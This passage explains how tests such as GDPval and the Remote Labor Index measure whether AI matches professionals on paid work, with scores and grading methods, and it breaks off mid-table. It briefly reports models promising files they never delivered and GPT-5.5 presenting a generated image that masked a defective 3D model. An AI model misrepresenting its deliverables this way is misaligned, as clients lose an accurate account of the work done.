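# Economic task-share tests for AGI and autonomous agent levels

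## The definitions, and what a test of them has to measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do roughly what people can do across a very wide range of tasks. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition. Under one family of definitions, a system qualifies as AGI when it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A task-share test is an attempt to measure this by finding the share of a defined body of paid work on which an AI system meets or beats a human standard.

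The question became practical on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but that users could decide for themselves whether Astra met the definition. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

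OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Brockman instead cited as evidence Astra's ability to operate a computer as a person does and its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with situations it has not met before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reported scores on professional tasks, including 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for the previous model. That figure is the success rate on one collection of tasks, so readers cannot use it to work out what share of economically valuable work Astra does better than people.

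Whether a system counted as AGI used to have financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, held certain exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when AGI arrived. According to The Decoder, The Information reported that the two companies' agreement used nearly the charter's wording but also required the systems to generate returns of around $100 billion for early investors. Willison's weblog records a later agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Brockman said in September 2026 that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract. One commitment in the charter still depends on it. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

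### The charter definition, phrase by phrase

The term "highly autonomous" does not specify how much human help is allowed. A person normally writes the assignment, supplies the files and checks the result, and OpenAI does not state which of these steps a person may still do. According to the company, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions when a user leaves a routine question unanswered, but waits for the user before making decisions with large consequences. Whether a system that waits is still highly autonomous presumably depends on how often it waits and for what.

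A test result can also depend on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, files, memory and repeated attempts. The same model can do more with a good scaffold than with a poor one. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if picking up a calculator made a person more intelligent.

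The word "outperform" doesn't specify what to measure. Brockman said that Astra can fill in forms and move through spreadsheets "often at superhuman speed", but employers also care about accuracy, cost and reliability, and a system may do better than a clerk on some of these and worse on others. Read strictly, "outperform" also excludes a system that only matches humans. Small changes in wording therefore change the test. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI's definition as a system that can do all economically valuable work as well as humans or better. Requiring "all" such work instead of "most" makes the test much harder to pass, although accepting work done only "as well as" humans makes it easier.

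The definitions differ on which humans a system should be compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *Position: Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), compares a system only with adults who have the skill in question. Most adults cannot draft a supply contract, so a system could do it better than nearly everyone in the representative sample and still lose to every commercial lawyer. Morris and colleagues also leave open whether the humans may use tools, including AI tools. They give the example of self-driving cars, for which a driver with modern safety aids is a more informative comparison than a driver without them. Similarly, an accountant who works with AI is harder to beat than one who does not.

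"Most" needs a denominator, which could be tasks, hours, jobs or wages. If a test simply counts tasks, an annual report weighs as much as a duty that fills every morning. "Most" could also mean 51% or something far higher. Under either reading, a system can qualify and still fail at some things. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such examples would disprove the claim Walsh doubted, that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities, but not a claim that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

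Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that the phrase "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement. What counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward. A test based on wages will include a nanny's paid care for a child but omit a parent's unpaid care for the same child.

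It is even less clear whether physical work counts. Nursing, cleaning and building are economically valuable in the ordinary sense, and the charter makes no exception for them. But Morris and colleagues suggest that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. This is weak evidence for excluding a large part of the economy, though most task-share tests do exclude it.

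OpenAI also uses a looser definition of AGI, as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, cites this definition alongside Brockman's remark "I think we're there". Johnson objects that nobody can measure it without first deciding which humans, at which tasks, under which conditions and with which tools. The charter's wording raises most of the same questions, but it at least names a standard to measure against. Brockman has come to regard the arrival of AGI as a matter of opinion. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalled that OpenAI once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

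### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a scale. They rate a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill, and its generality by the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The right-hand column below lists the people a tester would have to recruit to check each level.

| Performance level | Standard | People needed for the comparison |
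|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | none |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | unskilled people |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | enough skilled adults to find the median |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | enough to find the top tenth |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | enough to find the top hundredth |
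| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | the best person at each task |

The September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, which was "Virtuoso" in the original version. A general system reaches a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them and may be much better at a few.

Every general level from 1 upwards therefore implies a test with the same structure as a task-share test: a list of tasks, a human standard for each, and a required share. Morris and colleagues, however, want the list to consist of non-physical tasks that people value for any reason, including artistic and social reasons, and to cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Their levels would test paid work only if someone chose paid tasks for the list. They don't set the required share, but they expect it to be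 very high and probably below 100%.

"Levels of AGI" places OpenAI's charter definition at Level 4. That is a demanding reading, since a system that beats the median professional already outperforms humans in one plain sense. The paper also associates Level 3 with more and more industries becoming able to substitute machines for human labour. A test that compares the AI with a single professional per task cannot distinguish these levels, because nobody knows whether that professional is at the 30th percentile or the 95th.

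Autonomy has a scale of its own, which describes how a person and a system divide the work.

| Autonomy level | Who does what | Capability that makes it likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | the human does everything | none |
| 1: AI as a tool | the human controls the task and automates mundane parts | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a consultant | the AI has a substantive role, but only when a human calls on it | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
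| 3: AI as a collaborator | human and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an expert | the AI drives the work; the human guides it or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an agent | the AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

No autonomy level implies a task-share test. Each level is a choice about how to use a system, and Morris and colleagues stress that people may build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone. Even at Level 5, they expect the system to consult a human when appropriate, so an occasional question does not disqualify it. The phrase "highly autonomous" in OpenAI's charter seems to mean Level 4 or 5. If so, a full test of the charter definition would have to measure performance on most paid work while the system operates at one of those levels.

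### Occupations, tasks and wages

Lists of paid work usually start from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It covers roughly 900 occupations and breaks each into short task statements, about 19,000 in all. For registered nurses, one task is recording patients' medical information and vital signs. Workers and occupational experts rate how important each task is and how often it is done.

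Wage data supply the economic value. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates each occupation's number of employees and their average pay, and multiplying the two gives the occupation's wage bill. A researcher can then divide the wage bill among the occupation's tasks, but has to assume each task's share, because O*NET rates how frequent and important tasks are without recording how many hours they take. The wage survey also omits the self-employed, and both sources cover only the United States.

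A task statement is too brief to use as a test item. Someone has to turn it into a real assignment, with instructions and files, and that one assignment represents every version of the task that workers do.

With such a list, researchers measure at least three different things, and public discussion often runs them together:

- Work that AI could do. People or models read the task descriptions and judge whether AI could perform or speed up each one. No system attempts the work.
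- Work that AI passes in a test. A system produces a deliverable, meaning the finished work product such as a spreadsheet or report, and graders compare it with a human standard.
- Work that people use AI for. Researchers match records of actual use to occupational tasks, which gives a usage-based index.

What AI can do and what it is used for can differ in either direction. A system might translate legal documents well enough to pass a test while the courts still insist on a sworn human translator, so AI use for that task stays at zero. People also give AI plenty of work that nobody has tested it on. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system can do, since deployment faces legal and social obstacles unrelated to ability. They concede that a system's rated ability may overstate its ability in practice. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert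 because it drew better than most people, but add that it may have been only Competent in ordinary use because most users could not write good enough prompts.

### The general form of a task-share test

A task-share test has four parts: a list of *n* tasks, a weight *w* for each, a pass rule, and a threshold *T*. The weights add up to 1. The pass rule turns the graders' judgments on a task into a result *p*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the weighted sum:

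S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The system meets the definition if S is greater than T. In the charter's wording, "economically valuable work" determines the task list and the weights, "most" determines the threshold, and "outperform", "humans" and "highly autonomous" determine the pass rule.

In an imaginary cold-storage firm, people do only five tasks. For each task, graders repeatedly compare the AI's deliverable with a human professional's (the reference deliverable). The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the AI's deliverable. The win-or-tie rate also counts ties.

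| Task | Share of wages | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the monthly sales report | 10% | 65% | 80% |
| Answer customer complaints | 10% | 60% | 75% |
| Plan the staff rota | 15% | 55% | 65% |
| Draft a supply contract | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Repair the refrigeration units | 45% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose that the weights are shares of wages, that a pass requires a win rate above 50%, and that the threshold is one half. The AI passes the report, the complaints and the rota, so S = 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.35, and it falls short. If ties count in the AI's favour, it passes the contract as well, S rises to 0.55, and the system now does "most" of the firm's work. Other choices move the score further:

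| Tasks and weights | Ties do not count | Ties count |
|---|---|---|
| All five tasks, wage weights | 35% | 55% |
| All five tasks, equal weights | 60% | 80% |
| Repairs left out, wage weights | 64% | 100% |

The AI's work is identical in all six cells. If the threshold were 90% instead of 50%, only the bottom right-hand cell would qualify. Whether the AI passes can also depend on autonomy. If a manager had to correct the rota before the graders saw it, and the pass rule forbids such help, the 55% in the top row drops to 40%.

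Some tests report a pooled win rate across all comparisons instead of applying a pass rule to each task. If every task has the same number of comparisons, the pooled rate in this example is 44%, even though the AI passes three of the five tasks. Readers therefore need to know whether a headline percentage counts tasks or comparisons to interpret it.

### The main views

People who accept that AGI has something to do with work still disagree about which measurement counts. GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, rests on the view that experts can tell whether AI performs at expert level by comparing finished work products. Others accept only complete paid projects, judged by whether a client would take the result in place of a professional's. A stricter group wants the system tested inside a real job, where instructions change and earlier mistakes have consequences. Some look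 at what people use AI for and what it earns instead of testing it. Other researchers regard paid work as the wrong test of general intelligence and would measure cognitive abilities directly. Burnell and colleagues, who have designed such a measure, still consider tests on real work a necessary complement to it.

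## The view that graded work products show expert-level ability

OpenAI built GDPval because the usual economic evidence about AI lags behind what AI can do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, observe that researchers mostly track how many people have adopted AI, what they use it for and how much it has added to GDP. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy because regulations, habits and procedures had to change first. If AI spreads as slowly, the adoption and growth figures could stay low long after AI systems can do the work.

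Patwardhan and colleagues therefore propose measuring ability directly, by asking experts to compare AI deliverables with those of experienced professionals. They argue that this provides clearer evidence of what models can do, and does so before most employers have adopted them.

They see two further advantages. Graders of a finished work product can judge structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, as a client would. A win rate also has no fixed ceiling, since OpenAI could replace the human deliverables with a strong model's once AI systems regularly beat the humans.

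### How OpenAI makes and grades a task

The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI chose these occupations for their high total wages and mostly non-physical work. It has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the 2025 paper's scores come from these.

The people who write the tasks have 14 years of professional experience on average, and none has less than four. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, who had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. A task then takes shape as follows:

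1. The expert writes a request based on their own work, attaches any reference files it needs, and supplies a finished deliverable. They also match the request to the tasks that O*NET lists for the occupation.
2. An OpenAI model screens the submission for problems, such as a request that seems to need only five minutes of work. The expert decides whether to act on the model's comments.
3. A generalist reviewer checks the task against the project's requirements.
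4. A reviewer from the same occupation judges whether the task is representative, and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided.
5. A third reviewer sends comments back to the expert until the task is good enough.

Every task went through at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average task at seven hours of expert work. The median in the full set is four hours, and a few very long tasks, one estimated at 605 hours, pull the average up. Half of the tasks are worth less than about $150 at the median wage for the occupation.

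*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, shows one public task in full. The worker is the sound technician for a touring band with five members on stage, and has to draw a one-page stage plot that each venue will use to set up before the band arrives. Two singers use in-ear monitors but also want loudspeakers in front of them. The drummer also sings and needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position. The bass player also plays an accordion and an acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box.

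The deliverable is a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, an icon for every piece of equipment, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs at the top. The floor loudspeakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A model can fail this task by getting the sound connections wrong, overlooking a small instruction such as the direction of numbering, or producing a correct drawing that is too cluttered for a stage crew to read.

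Other tasks depend more on finding and combining information. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) summarises one in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client. The model receives a spreadsheet of prices and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and return an Excel file.

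To grade a task, experts from the occupation read the request and reference files, then rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the original study, each model attempted each of the 220 public tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name in its deliverables, and OpenAI's models often used em dashes.

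### The scores so far

The table below gives the official scores in order of publication. The 2025 scores come from Patwardhan and colleagues, the February 2026 scores from Brand and Burnham (writing for the research organisation Epoch AI), and the April 2026 scores from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

| Reported | Model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | labelled as wins |
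| September 2025 | o4-mini | 29.1% | labelled as wins |
| September 2025 | o3 | 35.2% | labelled as wins |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 39.0% | labelled as wins |
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | wins or ties |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 71% | 50% wins, 21% ties |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 60% wins, 14% ties |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | wins or ties |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | wins or ties |
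| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% | wins or ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% | wins or ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | wins or ties |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | wins or ties |

GPT-5's 2025 win rate of 39.0% may include ties, even though Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate without them. They rank Claude Opus 4.1 first, at 47.6% with ties included. If GPT-5 had won 39.0% outright, ties could have added only about eight points before it overtook Claude, whereas they later added 21 points to GPT-5.2's score.

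How close a model seems to human experts also depends on whether ties count. GPT-5.2 Pro's win rate was ten points higher than GPT-5.2's, but its lead shrinks to three points when ties are included. Epoch AI, which tracks the scores, shows only wins by default, while OpenAI's April table combines wins and ties. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties, because on some tasks the human deliverable leaves so little room for improvement that a tie is the best a model could achieve.

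Scores have risen steeply under either measure. The best wins-or-ties score went from 47.6% to 84.9% in about seven months. But differences of a point or two between recent models probably mean little. In the April table, both of OpenAI's premium Pro models scored below the ordinary versions.

Two features of the test may have helped the newer models. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks were written for a date that has since passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can now search the web than it was for the expert. The 220 requests have also been public since 2025, so some may have entered the training data of later models. The dated tasks are too few to explain a rise of 37 points, and nobody has published an estimate of how much exposure in training may have contributed.

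OpenAI left GDPval out of the tables it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. For professional work, it instead reported results such as 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 50.0% on a set of internal design tasks. Agents' Last Exam, which tests long-running professional workflows, had already featured prominently in the launch post for GPT-5.6 Sol and seems to have replaced GDPval in OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI gave no reason for the change, though a test on which the leading model already scores 85% leaves little room to show progress.

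Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that later versions of GDPval would add breadth, realism and interaction, but there is no sign yet of a revised version. Artificial Analysis was still using the original 220 public tasks in late November 2026. The April scores appear to be the latest official ones, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's work would compare with the experts' in a similar blind test.

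### Where the models did well and badly

The breakdowns by sector and task length come from the 2025 study, so they describe models that are now several generations old. The strongest of these models came close to parity with the experts in government, retail trade and wholesale trade. In some other sectors every model did poorly, and results varied just as much between individual occupations. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks became longer.

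Win rates also varied widely by file format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text. This may be because good layout impresses graders. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude excelled at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. They also warn that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so format alone may not account for the gap.

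According to the graders' written reasons, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed the instructions fully. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not deliver it. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when OpenAI prompted the model to convert its pages to images and inspect them before submitting. That prompt raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points.

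Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. OpenAI asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and they most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human ones. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. About 29% of the ratings described the work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that described it as catastrophic, a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, roughly 18% of its deliverables were unfit for use, and just under 2% could have done serious harm.

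On whether AI can produce usable work, these ratings are more favourable than the headline score. But even 2% may be too many for an employer in a field where a single catastrophic error is very expensive. Win rates don't measure the severity of errors, so a slightly inferior slide deck and a dangerous piece of medical advice count as the same loss.

### GDPval-AA, a ranking without human work

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI rarely tests other companies' models on GDPval. Artificial Analysis tests them with GDPval-AA, which uses the 220 public tasks but replaces the human graders with AI judges.

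Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Every model works in the same scaffold, with web search, a tool for running code and up to 250 turns per task. An AI judge is then given two models' deliverables for the same task, without the models' names, and picks the one that responds better to the request. The judge for each comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis uses these comparisons to calculate an Elo rating for each model, as chess federations do for players.

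On the standard Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead of its opponent should win this share of their comparisons, with ties counted as half a win:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 64%, and a 400-point lead to 91%. These predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them. Artificial Analysis therefore has to choose a reference point for the scale, and it sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600.

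A rating on the current leaderboard cannot show parity with humans, because the comparisons include no work by professionals. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error were about 26 points, so the three were practically tied. The ranking could be the same whether all of these models produced better work than the experts or all produced worse.

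An earlier version, GDPval-AA v2, did have a human reference point. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it in June 2026 and set human performance at 1000. Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1638 and GPT-5.5 scored 1531. If those ratings follow the standard scale, GPT-5.5's 531-point lead over humans means it should get about 95% of the credit in comparisons with human work. OpenAI reported 84.9% for the same model, even though it counted every tie as a full success.

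The gap has several possible causes. AI judges may rate AI work higher than human experts do, the two companies used different scaffolds, and a rating far from its reference point is sensitive to small errors. Artificial Analysis announced the human baseline without explaining how it compared the human deliverables with the models'. Both results put GPT-5.5 well ahead of the human deliverables, but the size of the lead is much less certain.

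GDPval-AA had the largest weight, 20%, in the June version of Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. The company removed it from the index in version 5.0 and now reports it separately. The index instead uses newer tests of office work, including one with multi-week projects and thousands of source files.

### Thousands of workers judge AI output

GDPval covers only 44 occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied a much broader sample. They started from the tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model could cut a worker's time by at least 10%. They wrote two concrete assignments for each selected task and used more than 40 AI models in total to complete them. People with experience of the job then judged the results. The preliminary analysis uses more than 17,000 evaluations of over 3,000 tasks.

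The graders rated the AI's work from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it, without comparing it with a human deliverable. A score of 7 means the work is minimally sufficient and the manager could use it without edits, 8 means average quality, and 9 means superior quality. The main results count every score of 7 or more as a success. This is an easier standard than GDPval's, because work can be just good enough to use and still be worse than what an expert with 14 years of experience would have produced.

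By this standard the models succeeded on about 60% of assignments. The rate ranged from 47% in legal occupations to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only tasks that involve text, not physical repairs. Success rates depend heavily on the standard used. For a task that takes a person eight hours, the curves that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all the models together give a rate of about 56% for minimally sufficient work, 45% for average quality and 24% for superior quality. Only the superior-quality figure comes close to measuring whether the models outperform humans, which is the criterion in OpenAI's charter.

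The study mainly aimed to find out how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. Researchers at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found a steep fall across 170 research and software tasks. When the fall is steep, a small improvement in the models can take a whole group of tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave.

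The results were closer to a rising tide. When a task took ten times as long, the success rate fell only from 60% to about 52%. In roughly three quarters of the job families, task length had no statistically detectable effect. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Progress of this kind would affect many occupations gradually and at the same time, though it could still be disruptive if it is quick.

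The success rate of the leading models on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Across task lengths, success rates rose by 8 to 11 percentage points a year. If that pace continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient level of quality by 2029, with success rates of 80% to 95%. Near-perfect reliability, or the same success rates at superior quality, would take several years longer.

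They treat this forecast as the fast end of what is likely, because limits on computing power or slower algorithmic progress could hold AI back. The GDPval scores suggest that the forecast could easily prove too slow, because its data end just before a jump in those scores. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and the best GDPval score rose by 37 points in the seven months after September of that year. However, the two tests use different tasks and pass rules, so their percentages do not convert into each other.

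### What a high score supports

Experts judged GPT-5.5's deliverables at least as good as those of experienced professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. This is good evidence that AI can produce expert-level documents, spreadsheets and presentations when someone has specified the job well and supplied the material. It is harder to dismiss than an exam score because the assignments come from people who do this work for a living. The worker-evaluation study makes it unlikely that the result is limited to the 44 occupations OpenAI chose, although it confirms only a lower standard of quality.

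The score is a pooled share of comparisons. It does not mean that GPT-5.5 can do 85% of economically valuable work, or even 85% of the work in those occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues describe GDPval as a "limited, initial cut" of knowledge work. They left out manual labour and any task that involves extensive tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. In the version published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) changed "economically valuable tasks" in the abstract to "economically valuable knowledge-work tasks".

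The GDPval paper acknowledges that the benchmark gives the model a precisely specified task and accepts a single submission, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse on shortened versions of the requests. Brand and Burnham add that the model receives only the files it needs, while an office worker has to find them among many others and keep the employer's policies in mind.

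Even a perfect score would therefore not persuade Brand and Burnham that AI could take over whole professions. They expect a change more like the one coding agents have brought to programming, where people hand over execution and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. They argue that a test would need more complete tasks, set in the messy context of real work, to show that a system could replace a worker outright.

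## The view that only complete paid projects count

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, hold that AI has automated a piece of work only when a client would accept the whole project. On this view, a test should consist of projects that clients paid for, and a model should get credit only for those it completes.

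OpenAI had already scored models by the freelance fees they would have earned. Its SWE-Lancer benchmark, released in February 2025, consisted of freelance software engineering jobs, and in the paper's subtitle OpenAI asked whether models could earn $1 million this way. A score in dollars gives more weight to higher-paid jobs, but SWE-Lancer covered only one profession. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI extended the idea to many kinds of remote work with the Remote Labor Index (RLI).

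### The case for whole commissions

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, argue that most tests of AI agents measure separate skills, such as programming or using a web browser, so high scores reveal little about whether a model could do a job from start to finish. They consider GDPval the earlier test most similar to theirs, and accept that it found models close to parity with professionals on writing, web search and administrative tasks. They think this result shows that AI could help professionals a great deal, but not that it could take over their projects.

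The parts of a project also have to fit together. One client in the index wanted five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, along with 3D models of the earbuds and their case. The earbuds have to look the same in all five clips, so an AI that can make one attractive clip may still fail the project.

Payment matters because it is evidence that somebody wanted the work. This partly answers Rebecca Johnson's objection that "economically valuable work" contains a value judgement, because a client makes that judgement here, not the people who designed the test. However, clients paid for most but not all of the projects in the index, and some of the prices are freelancers' estimates of a fair price.

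Mazeika and colleagues also chose not to use O*NET. Even its most detailed list of work activities includes items as general as reading materials to decide what to do next. A test could cover many such items without including much of what freelancers sell. They therefore based the index on the job categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work.

### How the index works

The index contains 240 projects from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, 3D modelling, graphic design, audio, architecture and data analysis. Together they represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth about $144,000. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours, compared with about seven for the average GDPval task. The median project took 11.5 hours and the longest took 450.

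The team hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs each, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 apiece. This produced 550 candidate projects. The team rejected many of them, partly because its selection rules exclude whole kinds of work, and added some projects that it had found online or commissioned.

Each project has three components:

- The brief describes the work, lists the material provided and specifies what the client expects to receive.
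- The input files contain whatever the freelancer needed, such as photographs, measurements or a voice recording.
- The reference deliverable is the professional's finished work.

The team kept the briefs close to the clients' wording but replaced company names and logos with invented ones. Most freelancers also reported how long the project took and what it cost.

An AI agent receives the brief, the input files, a list of file formats that the graders can open, and instructions not to ask questions. It must then produce every file the brief requires without help from a person.

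Three human graders compare each result with the professional's deliverable, judging as a reasonable client would, and the majority verdict decides. A 1 means the result falls short of the professional's work and the client would reject it, a 2 means it satisfies the brief equally well and the client would accept it, and a 3 means it is also better overall. The automation rate is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3, so a model can pass by matching the professional, although OpenAI's charter, read strictly, would require a 3.

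The graders overlook small flaws in the AI's work if the professional's version has similar ones. But a model gets no credit for a project that is nearly finished. To measure partial progress, the team also asks graders which of two AI deliverables is closer to acceptable, and converts their answers into Elo ratings with the human professionals fixed at 1000. At launch, the best agent had a rating of 509 and the worst 411, although the number of projects they completed acceptably differed by only four.

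### Two commissions and what the models delivered

One client wanted to redesign a bathroom and furnish an apartment. The input files included a scanned floor plan from the land register, photographs and extra measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with several realistic images, a board of materials and a 3D file. The client also asked for six furniture layouts, a clean technical drawing of the original plan, and separate plans for the lighting, electrical equipment, toilet installation and floor finishes. The original plan was metric, but the furniture layouts had to give dimensions in feet and inches.

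The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which presents the July 2026 results, compares three models' work on this project. The newer models drew more accurate floor plans and built more detailed 3D models than their predecessors, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom but had made it with an image generator. Its actual 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures, which a client who looked only at the picture could easily have missed.

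Another client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is a pointed oval. The freelancer received a photograph and a table of specifications, and had to deliver a new 3D model with photorealistic images in rose gold and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but closer inspection showed that the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded. The Center for AI Safety concluded that a client would not accept Fable 5's work on either project, or on a third, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

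The models of 2025 did complete a few commissions. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent, successfully made two Halloween advertisements for Facebook that had to combine pictures of recipes with a discount code. Other successes included making sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, writing reports and programming interactive charts. Most of these projects mainly required an image generator, an audio tool or code, while the apartment project required many files that had to be consistent with one another.

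### Why deliverables failed

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written explanations from roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 models. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because one deliverable can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | a video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
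| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | an empty file or the wrong format |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | a house that looks different in each 3D view |

A freelancer would notice many of these problems by opening the files. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the models' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking means watching a video, playing a game or looking around a 3D scene. The same lack of checking affected GPT-5's PDFs on GDPval.

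Better checking would help most with missing and corrupted files. It would help less with poor quality, the most common problem, because a model that detects an ugly drawing must still be able to make a better one.

### From six projects to 99

The next table shows how the scores have risen. The 2025 figures come from Mazeika and colleagues, those up to July 2026 from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the November figures from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The last column converts each percentage into a number of projects.

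| Published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
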